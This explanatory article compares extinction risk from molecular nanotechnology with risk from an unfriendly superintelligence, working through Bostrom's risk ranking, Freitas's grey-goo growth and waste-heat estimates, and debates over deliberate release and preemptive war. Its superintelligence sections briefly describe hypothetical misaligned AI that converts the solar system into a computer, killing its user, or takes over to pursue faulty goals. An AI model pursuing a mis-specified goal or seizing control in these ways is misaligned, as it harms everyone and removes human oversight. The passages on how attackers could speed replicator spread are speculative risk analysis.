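# Extinction risk from molecular nanotechnology compared with risk from unfriendly superintelligence

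## The two dangers and where the comparison began

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of making things by placing individual atoms or molecules exactly where a design requires. Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, usually imagined as a machine, that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Nobody has built either. Since the 1980s, both have appeared in arguments about how humanity might end, often in the same book or paper. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) listed ways humanity could die out suddenly, placing the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Most later comparisons of the two dangers start from that list, which is easy to misread without its definitions.

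### Existential risk

Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people are exposed) and intensity (how badly each of them would suffer). A stolen car is a personal loss that the owner can endure, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. Genocide is terminal for one people. An existential risk is terminal for everyone, in that its bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under the second half of that definition, people could survive an existential disaster, for instance by living under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

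Catastrophes from which humanity could recover fall outside the category. Bostrom's examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style empire that lasts for a decade, and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, though the cities attacked might never recover. By the same test, a nanotechnological accident that killed a billion people and then stopped would not count if the survivors could rebuild.

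Risk in this sense also depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still calls the test the first human-made existential risk, because the knowledge available then left some probability of disaster. Similarly, runaway replicators exist only on paper, and someone who thinks they are quite likely impossible still has reason to worry about them in proportion to the remaining doubt.

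### Molecular nanotechnology, assemblers and replicators

The word "nanotechnology" covers two very different activities. Most of what laboratories and companies do under that name concerns nanomaterials, such as fine particles, thin coatings, fibres and very small transistors. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) made the word popular, meant "molecular technology", which would control atoms and molecules one at a time. He contrasted this with "bulk technology", his term for everything from flint axes to silicon chips, in which the toolmaker handles atoms in huge numbers. Even a transistor on a 1980s microchip contained trillions of atoms.

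Drexler based his case on living cells, which already do a version of this. Molecular machinery in the cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA. A ribosome, a machine made of protein and RNA, then reads the RNA much as an old machine tool read punched tape, and links amino acids in the order the RNA specifies. The chain folds into a protein that can do a job such as cutting another molecule or pulling on a muscle fibre. Drexler took the ribosome as proof that machines on this scale can follow a program and build complex molecules. He expected engineers to start with proteins and then use protein machines to make tougher ones, since proteins stop working when they dry out, freeze or get hot.

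The proposal centres on the assembler, which Bostrom describes as a fairly general-purpose machine that could make many kinds of solid object, including stiff components, with atomic precision, given a detailed design, feedstock chemicals and energy. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who surveyed designs for self-copying machines in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), warn against calling it "universal". They point to Drexler's own statement that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". They also cite the physicist Mark Gubrud, who likened an assembler to a programmable enzyme because it brings the reacting molecule straight to where the bond should form.

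A replicator is a machine that makes copies of itself from materials around it. Bacteria are natural replicators. An assembler would be a dangerous replicator only if it carried instructions for building itself, could find its own raw materials and energy, and could survive outdoors. Bostrom describes a mechanical robot the size of a bacterium that can feed on dirt or other organic matter. "Grey goo" is the popular name for a scenario in which such robots multiply without limit and turn the biosphere into copies of themselves. Nanomaterials, such as the particles in a coating, may be poisonous, but they don't pose this danger because they can't copy themselves.

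An assembler does not have to be a replicator, and Drexler himself came to insist on this. In his 1986 book he had pictured "replicating assemblers" that would build products as well as more machines like themselves, though he argued that sensibly designed ones would need specially prepared materials and so would be harmless. In a letter at the front of the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) wrote that further study had shown replicating assemblers to be needlessly complex and inefficient. He now favoured factories of desktop size or larger. By his figures, a ten-kilogram factory would make ten kilograms of products in a few hours or less.

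If he is right, nobody needs to build free-living nanobots to develop useful manufacturing, and anyone who did build one would probably be doing so on purpose. But the technology would still allow very fast production. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the subject, its claimed capabilities include production systems that could double their capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, which is less than three hours. A government could use such systems to produce weapons quickly, with or without nanobots.

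According to Open Philanthropy's (2015) notes of a conversation with Drexler, people sometimes mistake criticism of one set of claims about nanotechnology for criticism of another. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler tried to estimate the boundary between what will probably be possible one day and what will not. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) dealt with particular manufacturing systems, and other enthusiasts have made their own claims.

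### Superintelligence, and what "unfriendly" means

An unfriendly superintelligence is one whose goals do not include human welfare, though it need not be malicious. Somebody might deliberately give it hostile goals, but the more common worry is that its makers will get its goals wrong by mistake. The term grew out of "Friendly AI", which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used for the project of building a machine that would reliably act for human benefit.

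Bostrom gives the example of a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and converts the whole solar system into an enormous computer to do it, killing the person who asked. He attributes this to the programmers mistakenly making a subgoal into a supergoal. A subgoal is worth pursuing only as a means to something else. People want the answer to a problem because it serves some further purpose, so they would stop looking long before the search killed them. If the answer is instead the machine's supergoal, or final goal, nothing in its programming makes it stop.

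The example assumes that the machine's goals are wrong in a way that leads to human extinction, and that its intellectual advantage gives it the power to carry them out. Bostrom states the second assumption openly but does not argue for it in his short entry on the subject. Much of the later debate about superintelligence concerns one or the other of these assumptions.

### From Drexler to Joy to Bostrom

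Drexler paired the two dangers from the start, naming replicating assemblers and thinking machines together as threats to people and to life on Earth in "Engines of Destruction", the eleventh chapter of *Engines of Creation*. The passage on replicators, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, compares them with ordinary organisms. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day could out-compete real plants and crowd the biosphere with inedible foliage. Tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could spread like blowing pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Drexler wrote that such replicators "could easily be too tough, small, and rapidly spreading to stop", but he added "at least if we make no preparation", a condition that people who retell the passage tend to drop.

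His treatment of AI in that chapter differed from Bostrom's later one. He saw much of the danger in the governments that would own the machines. Rulers have always needed people to work and fight for them. A state with replicating factories and thinking machines would need its people for neither and could discard them. This is a separate problem from a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal against everyone's wishes, including its owners'.

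The warning soon spread beyond the book. Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute the year the book came out, to advance the technologies he described and to prevent their "careless or malicious misuse". In his 2006 letter, he complained that science fiction, films and video games had reduced his ideas to bug-like nanobots that would inevitably run amok. He does not seem to have withdrawn the original chapter. When the anniversary edition appeared, the Foresight Institute reported, after an admittedly very quick check, that the main text had changed little.

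The computer scientist Bill Joy brought the pairing to a much larger public with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), a long essay in *Wired*. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. He dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a technology conference. Joy saw self-replication as the link between the three fields, since a robot, an engineered microbe or a nanobot, unlike a bomb, might make more of itself. He also feared that small groups or even individuals could use these technologies, which would require knowledge more than rare materials or large plants. He proposed giving up some lines of research altogether.

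The essay drew attention partly because of who wrote it. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and had co-chaired a committee that advised the US president on information technology. In a response that July, Sid Karin (2000), who directed a national supercomputing partnership, wrote that the article was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had taken the same worries to CNN and to forums of the Aspen Institute.

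Neither Drexler nor Joy put the dangers in order of likelihood. Bostrom did, in a paper whose first version dates from 2001. He divided existential disasters into four classes and called the first of them "bangs", meaning that Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, whether by accident or through deliberate destruction. His list of bangs runs as follows, with the likeliest cause of extinction first:

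1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered biological agent
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("gray goo")
7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters, such as a particle accelerator experiment that goes wrong
9. Naturally occurring disease
10. Asteroid or comet impact
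11. Runaway global warming

Bostrom presented this order as his own rough estimate, and said he meant it more "to provide a basis for further discussion than to make any firm assertions". He gave no probabilities for the individual entries, so the gap between first place and fourth could be large or almost nothing. He put deliberate misuse first mainly because he thought a destructive nanobot would be considerably easier to develop than a defence against it.

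The list also covers only bangs, and Bostrom entered superintelligence a second time under "shrieks", his name for futures in which some advanced form of civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In that entry, a flawed superintelligence takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given. Bostrom thought the shrieks as a group had "substantial probability". Misuse of nanotechnology has no second entry of this kind. The ranking therefore compares two causes of sudden extinction. Bostrom did not compare the total existential risk from each technology, which would require adding the shrieks to superintelligence's side.

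His audience may matter too. He presented an earlier version of the paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001, and he thanked Freitas, Gubrud and Joy for comments or discussions. These people took molecular nanotechnology more seriously than almost anyone else did. Other readers might have pressed him harder on whether the machines could work at all, though this is not an argument against his ranking.

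### Accident, malicious release and war

Nanotechnology appears twice on the list, and there are three scenarios behind the two entries.

Grey goo in the strict sense is an accident. Replicators escape from a laboratory or factory, or a harmless design changes into a harmful one, and the machines multiply in the open. Bostrom ranked it only sixth because engineers have many ways to prevent it. They could avoid self-replication, make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, seal them in, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working.

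In the malicious case, a person or group builds a replicator that can survive outdoors and deliberately releases it. Design precautions would not prevent this, since the builder would leave them out. Bostrom mentions that the replicators could poison the biosphere, burn it or block out the sunlight instead of eating it.

In a war, the destruction comes from states trying to protect themselves. It requires no mistake or wish to end the world, and it may not require replicators. In an essay archived by the Foresight Institute, Gubrud describes rival states rearming with fast-changing weapons that are untested in battle. Older arsenals, including nuclear weapons, become vulnerable to new forms of attack. Warning times shrink, and where forces are close together at sea or in space, the side that strikes first gains an advantage.

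Bostrom's top-ranked danger combines two risks with different culprits, malicious release and war, and he did not say how much each contributed. Someone who thinks lone fanatics will never get hold of an assembler could still rank the entry high because of war. If the two were listed separately, it is not obvious that either would rank above nuclear holocaust or superintelligence.

These categories also overlap. Bostrom compares nanotechnology to nuclear technology, which engineers could in principle have confined to reactors with no chance of destroying the planet. In practice, states built large arsenals and kept them on hair-trigger alert, which created a risk of accidental war. Armed forces that adopt nanotechnology might likewise accept a chance of serious accidents that no civilian engineer would tolerate. They might even make their systems risky on purpose, because a threat that could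 slip out of control can frighten an opponent more.

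## How self-replicating machines could consume the biosphere

In both the accidental and the malicious scenario, much depends on how fast loose replicators could multiply. Drexler wrote in 1986 that they might destroy the biosphere in days, but he gave no calculation to support the claim. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) worked out how quickly such machines could grow and what would slow them down. Robert Bradbury, who reviewed the paper before its release, wrote in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) that Freitas had urged the Foresight Institute not to comment on Joy's essay, which had just appeared, until there were some numbers to discuss. Later writers still use those numbers. For example, *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015), which considers how ruined planets might look through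 a telescope, takes its limits on grey goo from Freitas.

Freitas assumed in 2000 that someone could build the machines. He later asked, in *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of “Thermal Censorship”*, whether diamond-building reactions would be reliable enough at room temperature for a replicator to copy itself outdoors.

### Growth from a single machine

Freitas worried mainly that the machines would consume living matter, because it would give them both building material and fuel. The designs he considered consist largely of diamond-like carbon. Carbon makes up about 23% of living things by weight, but only about 0.03% of the rock in the Earth's crust. Rock also holds very little usable energy. Its natural radioactivity releases less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while nanomachine designs typically need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre.

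He estimated that the biosphere contains 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon and that all living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. If all of that carbon were built into machines, they would weigh about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. The rest of the biosphere would be what he called "lifeless chemical sludge".

A population in which every machine keeps building grows exponentially:

M(t) = M₀ · exp(t/τ)

A population of self-replicating machines grows from the mass of the first machine, M₀, to a total mass M in a time t = τ · ln(M/M₀). Here τ is the replication time, during which the population grows by a factor of about 2.7.

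Freitas started from a replicator of about 70 million atoms. Its mass was 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, roughly that of the smallest cell that could live independently. He based τ on a molecular arm that Drexler had designed to place about a million atoms a second. One arm would need 70 seconds to place all the atoms, and Freitas took 100 seconds as a reasonable minimum for the whole machine. The final mass is 7.1 × 10³² times the starting mass. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 75.6, so the conversion takes 75.6 × 100 s, or about 7,600 seconds (just over two hours).

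The formula assumes that each new part starts contributing to production as soon as it is finished. If a machine has to be complete before it can start copying itself, the population instead doubles every 100 seconds, and the 109 doublings needed take about three hours.

For most of the two hours, there would be nothing to see. The population would take 68 minutes to reach a total mass of one kilogram, and would gain half its final mass in the last 70 seconds. The size of the biosphere therefore has almost no effect on the conversion time, since halving it would shorten the process by only 70 seconds. The replication time, τ, has a large effect. If τ were 1,000 seconds, which is Drexler's estimate for a general manufacturing system and close to the generation time of the fastest bacteria, conversion would take 21 hours. If τ were one second, conversion would take 76 seconds, but Freitas thought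 such fast replication probably unachievable. Arms moving that fast would run hot, and heat makes them less accurate. One force sensor that gives a wrong reading 0.2% of the time at 300 K (27°C) would do so 16% of the time at 1,000 K.

### Distance, scarce elements and energy

The calculation so far treats the biosphere as if it all lay within reach. In fact the machines would have to travel. Freitas assumed that they would drift at the average speed of the wind, about 10 metres per second, which is also near the fastest that a nanorobot could fly under its own power. If N sites around the world each release some replicators, the time needed to cover the Earth is at least

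t = (1/v) · √(4πR²/N)

where v is the speed and R is the Earth's radius. A single release would take a little under a month to spread everywhere. Because of the square root, a hundred times as many sites cut the time by a factor of ten. With 10,000 evenly spaced sites the machines need about six hours, and with 100 million they need about 200 seconds. Freitas imagined aircraft scattering the seeds, much as they scatter leaflets in wartime. Distance would thus delay a leak from one laboratory considerably, but it would hardly delay an attacker who had prepared.

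The machines might also run short of particular elements. Freitas compared the composition of published nanomachine designs with that of the human body and the Earth's crust, and found that sulphur was the scarcest element relative to need. It makes up between 3.65% and 7.98% of the designs by weight, but only about 0.2% of the body and even less of the crust. A replicator that had to gather its sulphur from living matter could take up to 41 times as long to copy itself. At that rate, the two hours would become about three and a half days. The biosphere might also contain too little sulphur for a full conversion. All of it would be enough for less than a quarter of the 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines, so they would need to dig for the rest.

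This limit is weak, however, because it depends on the design. Nobody had designed those parts with scarcity in mind. Freitas described the sulphur problem as one for "current primitive designs", and he thought that careful choice of materials could largely remove the similar problems with phosphorus, nitrogen and fluorine.

Energy is a more basic requirement. Land holds about 10 kg of living matter per square metre, from which a machine could recover about 10⁸ joules. Sunlight supplies at most a tenth of that in a working day, so fast replicators would burn the living matter for energy. Burning the entire biosphere would use only about 0.5% of the oxygen in the air, but the machines might still run out of fuel. Diamond stores more chemical energy than wood or flesh, and Freitas accepted that the machines might be unable to turn all the carbon into copies of themselves on chemical energy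 alone. The unused carbon would escape as carbon dioxide, but the organisms it came from would still die.

Replicators that lived on sunlight would be much slower. Freitas considered machines made of silicon, aluminium and other elements common in rock, which would grow over bare ground like lichen. Even if they covered all the land and captured 30% of the visible light, they would need about 2.6 years to equal the mass of the biosphere. Replicators that ate living things would have to outpace plant regrowth. Freitas estimated that this would require removing between 0.4% and 10% of the biomass each year.

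### Waste heat

None of these limits rules out machines released at many sites converting the biosphere within hours. Freitas's main argument against such a fast conversion was based on waste heat, which building anything produces and which a planet can lose only by radiating it into space.

The Earth warms up until it radiates as much power as it receives. The power it radiates is

P = 4πR² · ε · σ · T⁴

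where T is the surface temperature in kelvins, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units), and ε is the emissivity, a measure of how well the surface radiates. Freitas set ε at 0.97, the value for soot. With the Earth's radius put in, this comes to about 2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ watts. He took the incoming sunlight as 1.75 × 10¹⁷ W, which on its own would hold the surface at 281 K, or 8°C. That is colder than the real Earth, mainly because he left out the greenhouse effect.

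Suppose the machines may warm the planet by at most 4 degrees, to 285 K. At that temperature the Earth radiates about 1.85 × 10¹⁷ W. Sunlight accounts for 1.75 × 10¹⁷ W of this, which leaves 1.0 × 10¹⁶ W for the machines. Freitas assumed that they would give off 100 MJ of heat for each kilogram they converted, or 5 × 10²³ J for 5 × 10¹⁵ kg of biomass. Releasing that much heat at 1.0 × 10¹⁶ W would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months.

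Without the temperature limit, the machines would release that heat during a last copying cycle of 100 seconds. Their output would be nearly 30,000 times the power of sunlight, and the surface would have to reach about 3,700 K to radiate it. Diamond burns in air at around 1,000 K, and wood can catch fire at about 500 K. Freitas regarded even 373 K, the boiling point of water, as a possible limit, because the machines could no longer use chemistry in solution above that temperature.

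The 4-degree limit would not slow the early growth. At 100 seconds per copy, the machines would reach a total mass of 10¹⁰ kg, about 0.0002% of the biomass, in less than two hours. Their heat output would then hit the limit, with about 19 doublings still to go. From then on, the machines together could add only a fixed mass each second, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. If the last doubling takes a time t, these doublings take t + t/2 + t/4 + …, or about 2t.

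Freitas says in his abstract that a conversion slow enough to add about 4°C will take about 20 months to finish, but this matches his figure for the last doubling alone at 285 K. In the body of the paper, he says that the whole heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long as the last doubling, and he calculates that it would take about seven months on a hotter planet, at 300 K. If this rule is right, the phase should take more than three years at 285 K.

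The mismatch seems to come from how he counted the heat. Converting all of the biomass releases 5 × 10²³ J of heat, but the last doubling converts only half the biomass. With that corrected, 20 months is the time for the entire heat-limited phase at 285 K, and the seven months at 300 K should be about three and a half.

Freitas's estimate may need a larger correction as well. Drexler meant the 100 MJ as the heat given off per kilogram of finished product, and Freitas estimated that the finished machines would weigh only 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg, so the total heat would be 1.2 × 10²³ J. This is also more physically plausible, because burning the whole biosphere would release only about 10²³ J, a fifth of the figure Freitas used. The conversion would then take between four and five months instead of 20. More recent estimates of the biosphere shorten it further. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume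 Necessary for the Origin of Life* uses a total of 550 billion tonnes of carbon, half of what Freitas assumed, which would reduce the time to about two months.

Some of Freitas's other simplifications made his estimate of the conversion time too short, though by less. He counted all the sunlight as heating the surface, but the Earth reflects about 30% of it. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) uses the same figure in a similar calculation of when human energy use would heat the planet to boiling point. Correcting for reflection and using today's average temperature of about 288 K lengthens the conversion time by roughly 40%. The idea that waste heat limits growth does not depend on nanotechnology. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) applies it to any civilisation whose energy use rises by about 1% a year, and finds dangerous heating within about 1,000 years.

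Freitas argued that the heat from burning the biosphere would not readily reach the oceans and land, which could in principle absorb all of it and warm by only about 0.01 degrees. The machines would be sitting on leaves and wood, and air conducts heat very badly. If the heat stayed in the biomass and the machines, it would raise their temperature by about 5,000 degrees. With a one-centimetre layer of still air above them, a conversion lasting 10,000 seconds would make the bottom of the layer some 7,000 degrees hotter than the top, while one lasting six months would make it about 4 degrees hotter. Freitas called these estimates crude and left it to later research to determine how much heat wind and rising air would carry away.

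### How much depends on the energy figure

The heat limit imposes a time proportional to the heat released per kilogram. Drexler's figure of 100 MJ/kg is for ordinary chemical processes in systems not designed to save energy. He also gave a theoretical figure of 0.1 MJ/kg for machines that work almost entirely in reversible steps, but Freitas pointed out that no known design came near it. The table converts some of Freitas's results for the last doubling into everyday units, using his own method of counting heat.

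| Surface temperature | 0.1 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 100 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 14 hours | 8 weeks | 19 months |
| 300 K (27°C) | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 373 K (100°C) | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

The longest of these times is about 50,000 times the shortest. The 20 months in the abstract is the slowest case in the table, which assumes the least efficient machines and the coolest planet. Freitas chose it because he expected early machines to waste energy, and he thought a replicator able to digest every kind of living thing would have to be so complicated that it would waste energy too.

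### Finney's and McCluskey's objections

In May 2000, subscribers to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical future technologies, discussed Freitas's paper. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Hal Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for adding hard numbers to the debate but thought he had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Finney argued that the 20-month figure applies only if the machines stay within 4 degrees of warming to escape notice. He found this absurd because people would notice the loss of New York whatever the global temperature. Bradbury agreed that the machines could not stay hidden for that long and said that the paper was meant to set general limits.

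Finney's second objection was to the figure of 100 MJ/kg, because it is for designs that ignore heat output, and someone who wanted the machines to stay hidden would make low heat output a priority. Freitas's own estimate for green plants is about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon fixed. Finney noted that at 10 MJ/kg, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks.

Bradbury replied that efficient machines would have to be slow. Living cells move most of their molecules by diffusion, which produces little heat but takes time, and he knew of no evidence that a machine could be both fast and efficient. In a separate message, he said that machines much more efficient than plants would have to work more slowly than plants. He also expected early nanotechnology to be less efficient than biology, which has had billions of years to improve.

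The trade-off between speed and heat is plausible, but it helps Freitas's argument less than it seems to, because the machines have to slow down anyway once the heat limit applies. A design that took a day to copy itself instead of 100 seconds would need 109 days for its 109 doublings. If slowing down had reduced its heat output to 1 MJ/kg, heat would hardly delay it, and it would still finish in much less than 20 months. Whether slower operation would save that much energy is an engineering question, and neither man gave a figure for it.

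The next day Finney made a different argument, that the heat itself would kill everything. Suppose someone scatters billions of seeds before any begin to grow, and the machines then multiply without regard to temperature. They would produce enough heat to warm the Earth by 4 degrees after converting only about 0.0001% of the biomass. Finney calculated that six or seven more doublings would produce enough heat to hold the surface at the boiling point of water (Freitas's equation gives five or six). At 100 seconds each, these doublings would take about ten minutes. Everything would be dead by then, though the machines might take weeks to convert the rest of the biomass.

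The machines would reach that power in ten minutes, but the planet would not boil that quickly, because its temperature would lag behind. According to Freitas, the atmosphere absorbs about 5 × 10²¹ J for each degree of warming. At Finney's boiling-point output, it would take about four hours to warm by one degree, and burning the entire biosphere would warm it by only about 20 degrees. But the machines would release their heat on and inside living things, which would get far hotter than the air around them. Finney's main point therefore still holds, that the machines could kill most of the biosphere long before they had turned it into copies of themselves.

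Bradbury answered that the machines could not grow so evenly. Deserts, polar regions and the deep sea have too little biomass or energy, so the machines would form local hot spots that defenders could find and destroy. He conceded that the plan would be a good way to end life on Earth if nobody stopped it, but doubted that anyone irrational enough to want this would have the resources. Finney replied that the fertile regions could still hold many billions of seeds, far too many to attack one by one. He added that people's motives were a separate question from whether an unstoppable threat existed. Yudkowsky (2000) agreed with Finney on almost every point.

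On another list, Peter McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, suggested three ways around the heat limit. The machines could begin digesting their food at moderate temperatures and finish once the area had heated up, though he did not expect this to change the results much. They could also carry heat from their advancing front to places they had already stripped, but he did not try to calculate the effect. Or they could put off most of the conversion. A replicator might turn a tenth of the local biomass into copies and store the rest, cut up and dead, in a kind of stomach. The destruction would then spread about ten times as fast as Freitas had calculated.

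McCluskey's third suggestion undermines the 20-month figure most, because it changes what is measured. Freitas calculated the heat from rebuilding the biosphere as machines, but the machines would only have to kill people and other living things for the disaster to be complete. McCluskey proposed calculating the least energy needed to disable a given mass of living matter, and then how long that would take. Freitas had considered a similar case in a section on malicious attacks, where the machines first multiply and then stop copying themselves in order to destroy, but he did not apply the heat limit to it. If McCluskey's factor of ten and Finney's 10 MJ/kg both hold, the seven months at 300 K fall to about two days.

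That is close to Drexler's original guess, but it requires machines more efficient than any Freitas thought likely, and someone would have to distribute them widely beforehand. Machines that leaked from a single laboratory would still take nearly a month to spread, however little heat they gave off.

### Why an accident is unlikely

Freitas did not think such a machine would appear by accident. A replicator that could eat the biosphere would have to meet many exact specifications at once, and he expected this to take a long period of deliberate work. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a breakdown of the task by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which studied the effects of molecular manufacturing. The machine would have to move around, keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light with a shell, carry a full set of blueprints and a computer to read them, break down whatever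 it found into simple feedstock, and build copies of itself from that feedstock. The tiny fabricators in a nanofactory would do only the last of these jobs, and they would stop working outside the factory.

The Center concluded from this that molecular manufacturing carries "absolutely no risk" of producing grey goo by accident. Freitas was more careful, calling an origin "solely by accident" highly unlikely except in experiments aimed at creating general-purpose artificial life. Researchers trying to produce something that could survive and reproduce might get a more capable replicator than they had planned, for example by using genetic algorithms, programs that vary a design at random and keep the versions that do best. He wanted an immediate international moratorium on such experiments in hardware. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) also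 treats an accidental origin as very improbable, because a stray design would have to happen to use elements that the biosphere can supply. It relies on earlier work by Drexler and a co-author for this and adds no new calculation.

In the near term, Freitas was more concerned about simpler machines that consume only a few materials. A replicator that consumed tyre rubber and the tar in asphalt would need far simpler chemistry than one that could break down a forest, and vehicles would carry it from road to road. He estimated the world's road asphalt at 3 × 10¹³ kg, about 0.6% of the mass of the biosphere. Losing it would be an economic disaster but not an existential catastrophe.

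## Deliberate release, defence and war

Freitas and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology both believed that someone would have to build grey goo deliberately. If they were right, people who want such a machine are more dangerous than careless engineers. Drexler warned in 1986 that a simple laboratory accident could end life on Earth, but by 2004 he thought that talk of runaway machines was distracting people from competition between states.

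### Safeguards against accidents

Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, called a replicator "inherently safe" if it could not evolve or survive a mutation, and did not compete with living things for resources. He proposed to achieve this mainly by combining two design rules. Under a "broadcast architecture", the machine does not carry a full set of instructions for building itself and works only while an outside computer transmits them. Under a "vitamin architecture", it depends on a part or chemical that it cannot make and will not find in nature. A machine that escaped from a sealed factory would then lack both the instructions and the part or chemical it needs.

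Evolution is a problem with bacteria because most small changes to their DNA still leave a living cell that natural selection can work on. Engineers might get the fragile designs that Bostrom wanted by encrypting a nanobot's stored instructions, so that one wrong digit can turn a long stretch of them into nonsense.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes how such ideas became a code of practice. After Drexler discussed safeguards in *Engines of Creation*, David Forrest proposed that the interested parties agree on standards for safe designs, safe procedures and tests for hazardous assemblers. Members of the Foresight Institute debated regulation throughout the 1990s. The institute then sponsored a workshop with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, and their work led to the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology in 1999–2000. According to Freitas, the guidelines also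 support speeding up defensive work by responsible groups while slowing development by "nations of concern". But a private institute could not enforce its guidelines, and the main worry was always developers who would not follow them voluntarily.

In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published "Safe exponential manufacturing" in *Nanotechnology*. In exponential manufacturing, production systems help to make more production systems, so capacity doubles repeatedly. In the passages that Freitas quotes, Phoenix and Drexler argued that factories could do this without moving about, using natural resources or mutating in small steps. They thought someone could still build an autonomous replicator, though "with great difficulty and little incentive", and that governments should prohibit it. They were more concerned about weapons, which would be easier to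 build and attract more money. That June, Drexler (2004) complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that fear of grey goo had diverted attention from this kind of strategic competition.

If their paper is right, there is no commercial motive for building a free-living replicator, but there might be other motives. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought that grey goo would have essentially no military value and only limited value to terrorists, but that someone might use it for blackmail. It also worried about irresponsible hobbyists, whom it compared to people who spread computer viruses.

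Freitas expands on the comparison with a story by the journalist Clive Thompson, who in 2004 visited Mario, an Austrian programmer who had put a program online that generated malicious software to order, with a stern warning that spreading the results was illegal. Skilled programmers often publish such code without releasing it, and less skilled "script kiddies" then release it. If the same happened with replicators, the person able to design one and the person reckless enough to release it could be strangers. Bradbury had doubted that anyone irrational enough to want to end life would have the resources to do it. This division of labour would get around his objection, but it would require assemblers to be as widely available as computers are now.

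### Bostrom's argument for misuse

Bostrom based his argument on the belief that a destructive nanobot would be easier to develop than an active shield, a worldwide defence that detects and destroys hostile replicators. He did not explain why, but one likely reason is that a shield fails if a nanobot gets past it anywhere, and it has to stop designs its builders have never seen.

If he is right, the nanobot will probably come first, and a period of vulnerability will last until somebody deploys a shield. Until then, governments would have to keep the technology away from anyone who might misuse it. Like Joy, Bostrom expected this to be hard because the technology would require no rare materials or large plants that inspectors could easily identify. He also doubted that anyone could contain the findings of open research.

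The danger grows with the number of owners. Suppose each owner of an assembler has one chance in 10,000 of releasing a destructive nanobot in any given year. With five owners, the yearly chance of a release is 0.05%. With 1,000 owners it is nearly 10%, and the chance over ten years is about 63%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the owners as independent, but it helps explain why Bostrom wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the technology.

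The comparison between nanobot and shield is the weakest step in the argument. Later in the same paper, Bostrom writes that people would like to know how much harder it would be to design a foolproof shield than a nanobot that can survive in the wild. The period of vulnerability also begins with the first dangerous replicator, not the first assembler. Such a replicator may come much later because it needs so much to survive outdoors, and defenders might have years to use assemblers first.

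Bostrom's scenario includes "design-ahead", in which people work out designs before they can build them. Plans for a replicator might already be on the internet when the first assembler starts working. Defenders could design ahead too, but they would still have to manufacture their shield in bulk and spread it around the world.

### The case for preemptive force

Bostrom concluded that the spread of molecular nanotechnology could justify war. In his scenario, a leading laboratory has just built a general-purpose assembler, other laboratories are close behind, and dangerous replicators will predictably be much easier to build than a shield against them. Somebody would sooner or later destroy the biosphere unless governments stopped the technology from spreading until a defence was ready. States would limit the uses of assemblers for a time and accept thorough monitoring, but would not have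 to ban them. A coalition would try to persuade any country that refused, and would use force if persuasion failed. Bostrom argued that a country pressing on without adequate regulation would endanger the world more than by "firing off several nuclear missiles in random directions". The coalition should use no more force than necessary, and might owe compensation to the attacked country's people.

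Many people who reject preventive war would probably accept a limited attack if it were the only way to save everyone, but it would be much harder to know that a real case met that condition. Governments would be relying on a forecast of which of two machines, neither yet built, was harder to build. They would also need to know what was happening in another country's laboratories, and the features that make assemblers hard to regulate would make a secret programme hard to find. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over stockpiles of banned weapons that turned out not to exist, and an assembler programme might leave fewer traces than a nuclear one.

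Force would also do little against some of the people Bostrom feared. An army can destroy a government's laboratory, but it may not know where to find the hate groups and lone psychopaths in his scenario. Bostrom thought that no ban on such a technology could be completely effective and that a single breach could be terminal. An attack would therefore only delay the danger, which would help if a shield were being developed. If the target had nuclear weapons, the attack might start the nuclear war that Bostrom ranked second on his list. A country that expected an attack would also have a reason to hide its work and turn it into weapons sooner.

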